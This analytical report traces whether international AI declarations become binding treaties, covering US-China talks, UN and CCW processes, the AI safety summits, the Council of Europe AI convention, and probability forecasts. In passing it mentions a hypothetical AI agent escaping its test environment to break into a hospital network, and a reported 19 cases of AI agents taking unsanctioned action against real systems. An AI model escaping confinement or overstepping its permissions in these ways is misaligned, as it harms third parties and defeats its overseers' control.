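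This difference matters because AI could determine almost everything about a decision before a human makes it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI may shorten the time for judgment and give commanders a list of options that omits better ones. Leaders under stress may also put too much trust in AI output that appears certain. Kimball considers human control necessary but insufficient because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold each other to account.

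In the terms of the earlier drone example, human control over nuclear launch is closer to a problem of trust than to one where a country gains by cheating. Neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so each can promise restraint without giving up much. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may be less willing to make that promise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could reportedly pass on launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, though people in a bunker still had a role.

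The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications called on all nuclear-armed states to follow the principle that humans, not machines, have ultimate control over the use of these weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare. The United States voted against it. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, including Britain and France, two of the three states that wrote the 2022 paper.

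These governments may still oppose letting machines launch missiles. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states do not want others to set any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. If so, the votes show that a government can hold a principle firmly enough to declare it with a rival and still refuse to let other countries turn it into a rule.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. In July the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the leaders had reached, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Its spokesman did not describe the consensus.

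The next summit, held in Washington in September, produced more detail. In a fact sheet, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. For example, the fact sheet does not specify whether Washington would have to report it, or how soon, if an AI agent built by an American company escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese hospital's network.

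The United States and China both said they would set up an AI safety channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's summary of the talks, Xi also said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse.

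The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Two months later, Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting used "super intelligence" only when summarising Trump, and the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence when summarising Xi. This difference over a name is a reason to read either government's account of an unwritten agreement on military decisions carefully.

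The November understanding is known mainly from Bessent's interview with CNBC, and his descriptions of it do not quite match. As quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", adding in the same sentence that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

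The first version would require a human to take part when a single drone chooses a single truck to attack, which would restrict some autonomous weapons more than the description and human-control wording that states agreed on in Geneva in September. The last version would barely restrict how either army fights, because a general could make the human decision by ordering an offensive and then leave thousands of individual attacks to machines.

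Xinhua's Chinese-language report does not mention military decisions. It repeats Xi's broader remark about human control and says Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. Such summaries are selective, so the omission does not amount to a denial. But China included the sentence on nuclear weapons in its 2024 summary, which suggests that it will publish a shared commitment when it wants others to know about it.

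Trump told reporters only that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed to a written text in Shenzhen. In it, the three countries said that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Putin said after the summit that nobody would be forced to comply. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first made the statement about nuclear war in 1985. The five recognised nuclear powers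 repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

### A president against global rules

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he also said that the United States would not allow such regulation. He called AI almost entirely good but said it had some bad elements that needed careful handling.

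This is compatible with an understanding between two leaders. An agreement with Xi leaves Trump in control of its terms, while a UN process would give more than a hundred other governments a say. A preference for that control could explain why the United States accepted an incident channel with China in September and helped to block a treaty mandate in Geneva in November. If so, bilateral statements are currently more likely to lead to an American obligation than declarations endorsed by far more states.

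Bessent, however, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead in AI but that this competition would not affect the understanding on human involvement. That is easiest to believe if the understanding covers only decisions that both armies would leave to humans anyway. Klare notes that the United States used the Maven targeting system to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026. A rule that slowed such systems could put an army at a disadvantage if its enemy ignored the rule, and violations would be hard to detect.

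### What is on paper

| Statement | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons, 2022 | A joint American, British and French paper | How anyone could check |
| Human control over nuclear weapons, 2024 | Separate American and Chinese summaries | Whether it covers warnings and lists of options |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | A White House fact sheet and China's summary | What the two sides will negotiate, if anything |
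| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Announcements by both governments | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Human part in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Its wording, and whether China describes it the same way |

None of these is a treaty. The 2022 and 2024 statements are the firmest on substance, because the governments published what they had said. The incident channel is the most practical, though it only allows governments to communicate and sets no rules for what they may do.

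Trump and Xi could create a legal obligation without a long negotiation, either by making binding public promises, as France did on nuclear tests, or by signing an agreement. Many binding agreements that the United States signs do not go to the Senate for the two-thirds vote that the Constitution requires for treaties.

The incident channel would be the easiest place to start. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline through a legal agreement that took effect the day they signed it. In 1972, they signed another to prevent incidents between their navies. Neither agreement required them to give up ships or missiles. A similar agreement on AI could define a reportable incident, set a deadline for reporting it, and name the offices that must respond.

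The United States and China have usually chosen non-binding arrangements over binding agreements. Their 2014 memoranda on encounters between military ships and aircraft had no legal force. China has also broken off military contacts during political disputes, as it did in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. If the two countries had a legal duty to answer each other's calls, breaking off contact would violate it, but the duty could not ensure that either side answered.

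An obligation to keep humans in military decisions would be much harder to write. The two governments would have to define a "major military operation" and say whether a human must approve each target or only the operation as a whole. They would also need a way to verify compliance. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer studied a target or approved whatever the software suggested. Each side could record who approved what and share some of those records after an incident, though armies rarely want to show them to a rival.

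The next step for the endorsed texts would be a negotiating mandate, which the General Assembly could create by majority vote. The states that have endorsed REAIM's texts already share some of the vocabulary a draft would need. But they endorsed those texts on the understanding that they were not binding, and many of them did not endorse even the 2026 version, which was concrete but voluntary. Governments that prefer to work with the leading powers first will be watching the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. The two countries have also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which would be an obvious place to put the November understanding in writing.

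## Summit commitments and the first binding treaty on AI

Civilian AI has its own series of summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India held the next three. At all four, governments issued declarations that create no legal obligations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose 46 members include every EU country, began preparing a treaty on AI in 2019, four years before Bletchley. It opened the treaty for signature in September 2024.

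### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Endorsers of the main text | United States | China | Most specific promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study the risks of advanced AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Propose thresholds for severe risk in time for Paris |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Monitor AI's energy use and its effects on jobs |
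| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Share tools, research and training through voluntary platforms |

At Bletchley, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China had not endorsed such a warning together before, but it left both free to set their own policies. Britain and the United States also announced government institutes to test models, and the participants backed a scientific report on the risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since led two editions of the report.

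In Seoul, ministers were more specific, naming capabilities that would worry them, such as evading human oversight or helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. They promised to work out thresholds beyond which the risk would be severe, with proposals due at the Paris summit nine months later. Sixteen companies made their own commitments, and four more joined later. China's government took part in the meeting but did not endorse the ministers' statement, though the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments.

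The French hosts widened the subject to jobs, energy and access to technology, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to endorse it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Britain's real motive was to stay close to Washington, which the government denied.

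India asked for less in the New Delhi declaration, which was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through skills, cheaper access to computing and economic growth. Its platforms were voluntary, and it put no duty on developers. The American government, which rejected global AI rules, could therefore endorse it. Britain could too, as could China, which had long called for developing countries to have more access to AI.

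The commitments became more specific between Bletchley and Seoul and vaguer after that, while the number of endorsers roughly tripled. This fits the idea that governments sign more readily when they have to commit to less, but four summits are too few to establish that. The pattern may also have other causes, since the American government changed in January 2025, and France and India had always wanted to discuss more than safety.

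### What became of three promises

Governments have largely kept their promise to set up safety institutes. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of them in November 2024. Several have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, America's is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network has become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

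Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that in July 2026 the British institute reported 19 cases, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. They studied places that host no developer of the most advanced models, and found that almost none of the evaluation bodies there had power to act on their findings.

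The companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would keep the risks below them. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. In 2025, METR, an independent evaluator, counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published policies.

In 2025, Lily Stelling and three colleagues scored those twelve policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or which capabilities would make it pause development, although the Seoul commitments had centred on such thresholds. The study covered only written policies, so the companies' conduct could be better or worse. Jennifer Wang and colleagues similarly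 scored 16 companies on their voluntary promises to the White House, and the average was 53 per cent, based on what the companies had disclosed.

Competition has put pressure on AI companies' safety promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was keeping its commitments. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while its competitors carried on.

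Governments never produced the thresholds for severe risk that they had promised for Paris. Lawmakers have instead set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. These compute thresholds determine which developers have duties, but not the level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

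### Promises that became law

Californian and European laws now make some of the companies' Seoul promises binding. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Both laws apply to leading American companies, most of which are based in California and sell their models in Europe, so the most capable developers have legal duties without a treaty. However, Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers European enforcement against these companies politically fragile.

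It is uncertain how much the Seoul summit contributed to these laws. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks in 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act that December, five months before the summit. The summit probably led some other companies to publish frameworks sooner. California's largest developers already had frameworks by the time the state legislated, so the law required them to continue an existing practice.

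In most other places, binding rules on developers are rare. Schwab and colleagues examined provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. National rules have thus converged much more in subject and vocabulary than in legal force, which supports only the weak form of the claim.

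### A scientific panel and a dialogue at the UN

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Their reports may inform policy but must not prescribe it or cover military uses. Even so, the United States voted against the list of experts in February 2026, when the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2.

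The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The resolution that created it provides for a summary by the two chairs, so governments had no common text to negotiate or sign and took on no new obligations.

A scientific panel can come before a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a climate convention two years later. The General Assembly had set up a committee in December 1990 to negotiate that convention, but it has given nobody a mandate to negotiate a treaty on AI.

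### Five years of drafting behind closed doors

The Council of Europe gave its negotiators such a mandate. Its foreign ministers decided in May 2019 to examine whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and a committee reported back in December 2020. Stoyanova (2025) recounts in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that one of the committee's options was a framework convention, which states broad principles and leaves governments to decide how to apply them. The committee argued that detailed rules might be premature and could obstruct innovation, and that more states would accept a looser text.

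A second committee negotiated the treaty from 2022 to March 2024 under a Swiss chairman, Thomas Schneider. The 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, exactly five years after the meeting where they first took up the idea.

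National positions must have shaped the text, but outsiders can trace very few of them. States did the hardest bargaining in a confidential drafting group. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in 2025, the committee's secretariat replied that they were not open to the public, and neither were the states' positions they contained. The campaign group Statewatch had, however, obtained some governments' comments on the first draft. Schneider defended the secrecy during the talks, arguing that delegates needed to take positions without being quoted in public.

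The negotiations are weak evidence that public declarations lead to treaties. Most governments gave their national positions in private, after the Council of Europe had decided to aim for a treaty.

### What the drafters borrowed

The treaty's definition of an AI system came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD adopted this version on 8 November 2023, and the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same one. According to the treaty's explanatory report, one reason for using this definition was to harmonise terminology across countries.

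The OECD's recommendation on AI, which contains the definition, is not legally binding. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that it is a political commitment by 38 members and eight other countries. Its definition is the clearest case in AI of wording that moved from soft law into a treaty. Negotiators could adopt it easily because many of their governments had already agreed to it and a definition alone obliges nobody to do anything.

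The explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political declarations that inspired the negotiations. This is the most direct link between the summits and a treaty, but it is weak. The committee had published its first draft sixteen months before Bletchley, and the report does not trace any clause to the declaration.

European law contributed more to the treaty. Its drafters took account of the AI Act, which the European Parliament passed the month they finished their own text, and both texts use a risk-based approach. The Act sorts AI systems into categories, bans some uses and sets detailed rules for others. The treaty has no categories and calls for governments to match their measures to the severity and probability of the harm. Stoyanova argues that this makes the treaty more abstract but not necessarily weaker, because governments must still meet their existing duties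 under human rights law.

### Companies, national security and defence

The treaty's first drafts covered both public authorities and private companies. They also gave people rights to access records about an AI system's use, to have a human review, and to know when they were interacting with an AI system. In July 2023 a new draft removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights. It kept the right to know that one is interacting with AI and, in some cases, to ask for a human instead. The final text provides for notifying people that they are interacting with AI, but not for the option of a human.

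During negotiations on the first binding AI treaty, the EU news outlet Euractiv reported that the United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. Civil society critics blamed the American delegation for weakening the safeguards and for getting campaigners excluded from the drafting group. Stoyanova cautions that any single state's influence is hard to document.

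The compromise requires every member to address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and to declare which it has chosen. The explanatory report allows those measures to be voluntary, so a government could meet its treaty obligation by encouraging companies to make non-binding promises.

The table shows how the treaty would apply to six uses of AI.

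| Use of AI | Does the treaty apply? |
|---|---|
| A city ranks applications for welfare | Yes |
| A contractor ranks them on the city's behalf | Yes |
| A bank decides whom to lend to | The state must address the risks, but chooses how |
| An intelligence agency analyses calls to protect national security | The state does not have to apply it |
| An army selects targets | No |
| A laboratory tests an unreleased model | Only if the test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

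When governments use AI for national security, they must still obey other international law, including human rights treaties. The EU's AI Act also excludes national security, so the EU had little reason to oppose the treaty's exemption.

Military AI was never really open to negotiation in the first binding treaty on AI, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. The drafters took the treaty's exemption for national defence from that statute. The Council of Europe therefore could not have used the treaty to regulate autonomous weapons.

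### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, and has received one. The newest official list, in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows 21 signatories: 15 members of the Council, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

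The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). Because the EU is not itself a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts toward the five the treaty needs to enter into force, but not toward the three that must come from Council members. None of the EU's 27 member countries has signed separately. Unless some of them do, those three ratifications must come from the Council's 19 other members, 15 of which have signed.

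Some websites wrongly report that the treaty is in force or was about to be. A later update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, claims that Britain, France, Norway and Moldova had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. None of the four has ratified it, and France has not signed it. *Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* claims more than 30 ratifications by early 2026, which is more than the number of signatories.

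Official wording may have contributed to the mistake. The Council of Europe calls the convention the first "international legally binding treaty" on AI and lists the EU under "Parties". Both phrases describe the treaty as it will be once it takes effect, but it does not yet bind anyone, including the EU. Even if four more governments ratified it before the end of December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027.

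The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, but Swiss law has to change first. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for sending a draft bill out for consultation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, now schedules the consultation for spring 2027. Parliament has to consider the bill after that, so Switzerland will probably not ratify before 2028.

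The Council of Europe's earlier treaties also started slowly. Its 2001 convention on cybercrime took about 28 months to get the number of ratifications that the AI convention also needs, and the AI convention has been open for 27 months. The 1981 convention on data protection took more than four years to enter into force and has since gained over 50 parties, so a slow start doesn't mean the AI convention will fail.

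### Why governments could agree on this treaty

The Council of Europe had experience making treaties. The AI treaty was number 225 in its series, and the Council had a secretariat, a procedure and a committee instructed to write a legal text. The summits had none of these, and each new host chose a new agenda. The CCW in Geneva has the institutions but no mandate for a treaty. Russia had no veto in Strasbourg because the Council had expelled it in March 2022, shortly before the negotiations began.

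The negotiators' legal systems were also fairly similar. All 46 Council of Europe members are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, and according to the explanatory report, the AI treaty creates no new human rights. Governments had already accepted the duties involved, so the drafters only had to apply them to a new technology. The governments least likely to accept those duties were absent. China did not take part, and Schwab and colleagues note that nobody from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia did either.

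Finally, the duties were weak enough to accept. Members may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws or administrative guidance can be enough. The EU has declared it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so ratification committed it mainly to a law it already had. This is the kind of shallow agreement that Downs and his colleagues warned about. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles to companies in full, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

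The treaty does require some countries to change their laws. Switzerland has no general law on AI, and to ratify the treaty it is now drafting rules on transparency, discrimination, data protection, supervision and risk assessment. Stoyanova thinks the treaty's principles could also guide the European Court of Human Rights, which often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the human rights convention. If so, the principles might affect countries that never ratify the treaty.

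A conference of the members' own representatives will review how members carry out the treaty and can make recommendations, but there are no inspectors or penalties. The treaty lets each government decide whether to ban particular uses of AI. It does not limit how capable a model may become or set the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under Biden, but is very unlikely to ratify it under Trump. China has not signed. Unless that changes, the treaty will take effect without the two countries whose companies build the most capable models, and it will affect those companies mainly through the laws of the countries where they sell.

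## Estimating the chance that a declaration leads to a treaty

Six conditions recur in the older cases and might explain why some declarations ended in treaties:

- Low value: the leading powers could give up what the treaty bans at little military cost.
- Checks: they could detect serious violations.
- Sponsor: at least one leading power pushed for binding rules.
- Draft: negotiators had a fairly complete text before the final bargaining.
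- No veto: states could adopt a text over the objections of a leading power, or without it.
- Pressure: a frightening event or a public campaign pushed governments to act.

| Case | First declaration | Treaty text | In force | Leading powers bound | Conditions present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1969 | 1971 | 1975 | Yes | Low value (for the United States), sponsor, draft |
| Chemical weapons | 1969 | 1992 | 1997 | Yes | Low value, checks, sponsor, draft, pressure |
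| Landmines | 1992 | 1997 | 1999 | No | Draft, no veto, pressure |
| Cluster munitions | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | No | Draft, no veto, pressure |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | Yes | Low value, checks, sponsor, draft, pressure |
| All nuclear tests | 1985 | 1996 | No | No | Checks (except on very small tests), sponsor, draft, no veto (on adoption only) |
| Anti-satellite tests | 1983 and 2022 | None | No | No | Low value, checks, pressure |
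| Conduct in cyberspace | 2011 | None | No | No | Sponsor (Russia) |
| Autonomous weapons | 2012 | None | No | No | Draft, pressure |
| Military AI in general | 2020 | None | No | No | None |
| AI and human rights | 2019 | 2024 | No | No | No veto (for Russia or China) |

Some entries are debatable. For example, the Soviet pledge of 1958 covered all nuclear tests, but the treaty that followed banned only some.

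### Which conditions matter

Among the older cases, the combination of a sponsor and little value in the restricted activity best distinguishes those that bound the leading powers from those that did not. All three that bound them had both, and each of the other five lacked at least one. The 1996 test ban had a sponsor but would have required the nuclear powers to give up something they valued. Destructive anti-satellite tests have little military value, but no leading power has proposed a treaty against them that its rivals would discuss.

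This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. There are 41 ways to choose one, two or three of the six conditions. If someone filled in the eight older rows by tossing a coin, there would be almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one of those choices matched the three successes exactly. Knowing the outcomes also makes it easier to notice the conditions that fit them.

A ready draft seems to help a declaration lead to a treaty, but it is clearly not enough. Autonomous weapons already have a draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published on 4 September, counted more than 70 states that accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations. Hours later, American and Russian diplomats finished cutting that text.

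Whether compliance could be verified does not explain which cases produced treaties. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and anti-satellite tests are easy to detect but no treaty bans them. Verification had more effect on whether states kept their promises. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major arms control agreements outside the nuclear field have required verification since the Second World War, and states have abandoned one of them, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

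Removing the veto affects which states join a treaty. Both treaties that states negotiated without the largest powers took effect quickly, but those powers did not join. There was public pressure in cases with every kind of outcome, so pressure alone is a weak predictor.

### Base rates

Five of the eight older cases produced a treaty in force, and three of those treaties bound the main holders of the weapon or capability. A common way to turn such a small sample into a forecast is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that three successes in eight do not look more certain than they are:

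(successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = (3 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 40 per cent

The same rule gives a 60 per cent chance that a declaration leads to a treaty in force, whoever joins it. Even if the eight cases were a fair sample, the rate for treaties that bind the main holders could easily be from 17 to 66 per cent.

The eight cases are not a fair sample, because people remember them partly for the treaties they produced. Suppose that governments also made pledges on twenty other subjects that came to nothing and are now mostly forgotten. The rule then gives 4/30, or 13 per cent. Twenty is only an illustration, since nobody has counted the forgotten pledges, but it shows that the answer depends more on the missing cases than on the known ones. The eight cases are also not independent. The campaign against cluster munitions copied the one against landmines, and negotiators discussed biological and chemical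 weapons together for decades.

Estimating a base rate would require a list of declarations, including those that didn't lead to a treaty, and no such list seems to exist. Larger collections of treaties don't solve this problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) uses figures from a sample of 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed. The sample is useful for studying what treaties contain, but it includes only agreements that states concluded.

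13 per cent is therefore a better starting point than 40 for a new declaration when nothing else is known about it. The estimate for autonomous weapons should be lower still, because they lack both conditions that separate the older cases. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert cites a Pentagon memo of January 2026 that calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI. He also cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes designed to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

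### A forecast for autonomous weapons within the CCW

The strong form of the claim would be true for autonomous weapons if a binding CCW protocol were in force by the end of 2035 and the United States, Russia and China had all consented to it. This requires several steps, and each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The numbers are judgements, and other informed people would choose different ones.

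| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The experts agree on a text by the end of 2028 | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| The parties decide that it will be binding | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| They adopt it | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| The United States, Russia and China consent by 2035 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| It enters into force by 2035 | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| All five steps | 0.05% | 1.3% | 11% |

The experts reached consensus in 2019 and in September 2026 by leaving out whatever a leading power would not accept. The high estimate assumes they do so again, which would make agreement by 2028 quite likely. The low estimate assumes that Russia or the United States lets the deadline pass, which would do little harm to either country. The central estimate is slightly above one half because a text with little substance and uncertain legal status is easy to accept.

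Agreeing on a binding form is the hardest step. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia both want open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. The low value is for the case where neither changes its policy. The high value is for the case where the decision slips past January 2029, a new American president favours a protocol, and Russia finds the text harmless. An estimate of one in ten leaves some room for the second case, but it is low because Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in November.

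The central value for adoption is 80 per cent because most of the political dispute would be over once every party had agreed that the text should be binding. The high value is based on the assumption that this was the only remaining dispute, and the low value on the possibility of another round of last-day cuts like the one in September.

The United States, Russia and China all joined the CCW's 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions within seven years, which supports the high value of 50 per cent for consent. But that protocol mostly concerned clearing up after a war, and rules on autonomous weapons could affect how armies fight. The US Senate would probably have to approve such rules by a two-thirds majority, and each of the three governments might wait for the others. If all these obstacles applied, 10 per cent would be reasonable, and the central value falls between the two.

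A CCW protocol needs only 20 states to take effect, and the 2003 protocol did so three years after it was adopted. Only the low value allows for a protocol being adopted too late to take effect before 2035.

Multiplying the central values gives 0.55 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95, or about 1.3 per cent. The possibility that states agree on a protocol after 2028 could raise the total to around 2 per cent. Without the requirement that the three leading powers consent, the estimate is about 4 per cent for any CCW protocol in force.

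Multiplying all the low values or all the high ones exaggerates the range if the errors are independent, since some would probably cancel out. Here the errors are partly connected, because a Russian government that wanted a treaty would make every step easier. The high result is therefore more plausible than it would be for five unrelated events.

### A forecast for a treaty outside the CCW

Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that states should leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and follow the model of earlier humanitarian disarmament treaties. The table gives the estimated chance that they will do so.

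| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| States open treaty negotiations elsewhere by the end of 2030 | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| They adopt a binding text by the end of 2032 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| It enters into force by the end of 2035 | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| A treaty is in force | 9% | 34% | 68% |
| The United States, Russia and China have also consented | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| A treaty is in force and binds all three | Under 0.01% | 0.3% | 2% |

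There are plausible hosts for talks outside the CCW. Norway, which hosted the decisive meetings on landmines and cluster munitions, asked the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". According to Løvold, Belgium warned the committee that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW. If governments act on such statements, 80 per cent is possible. But the new CCW mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028, and some supporters of a treaty oppose a rival forum. The low value is for the case in which they prevail. The central value is based on the two outcomes being equally likely.

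Once talks begin, negotiators will probably agree on a text. They finished the landmine treaty 11 months after Canada's invitation and the cluster munitions treaty 15 months after the first Oslo meeting. The high value assumes a similar pace. The low value is 60 per cent because autonomous weapons are harder to define and American allies may hesitate to offend Washington. The central value is closer to the high one because most of the states taking part would already have wanted a treaty.

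The earlier treaties took effect about 17 and 26 months after adoption, and similar intervals would leave enough time even for a text adopted in 2032. The low value applies if the treaty needs more ratifications to take effect, or if governments near Russia persuade others to wait. The central value allows for ordinary delays in parliaments, and the high value for few delays.

None of the three leading powers has joined the treaty on cluster munitions or the landmine treaty, which took effect 27 years ago. A one per cent chance that all three join a binding AI agreement is therefore not an especially pessimistic estimate. The low value is based on this record continuing, and the high value on a shared shock changing policy in all three countries.

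Across both routes, the chance of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2035 is a little more than one in three, and the chance of one that binds the United States, Russia and China is about one in fifty.

### How other forecasters see it

Metaculus is a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events. Its questions concern somewhat different events from those in the chains.

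| Event | Deadline | Chance | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---:|---|
| The United States signs a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons | Before 2031 | 5% | October 2025 |
| The United States and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 |
| Both sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | By 2030 | 26% | October 2025 |
| | By 2035 | 40% | October 2025 |
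| Both are party to such a treaty | By 2030 | 16% | October 2025 |
| | By 2035 | 25% | October 2025 |

The 5 per cent is the forecast on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021), down from 11 per cent in December 2024. It is higher than the estimate from the CCW chain, but it concerns one country's signature, while the chain requires three countries to be bound. Read literally, the question could resolve "no" even if the United States were bound by a CCW protocol, because states accept these protocols by notifying their consent, without a separate signature. It could also resolve "yes" if the United States signed a ban elsewhere but never ratified it.

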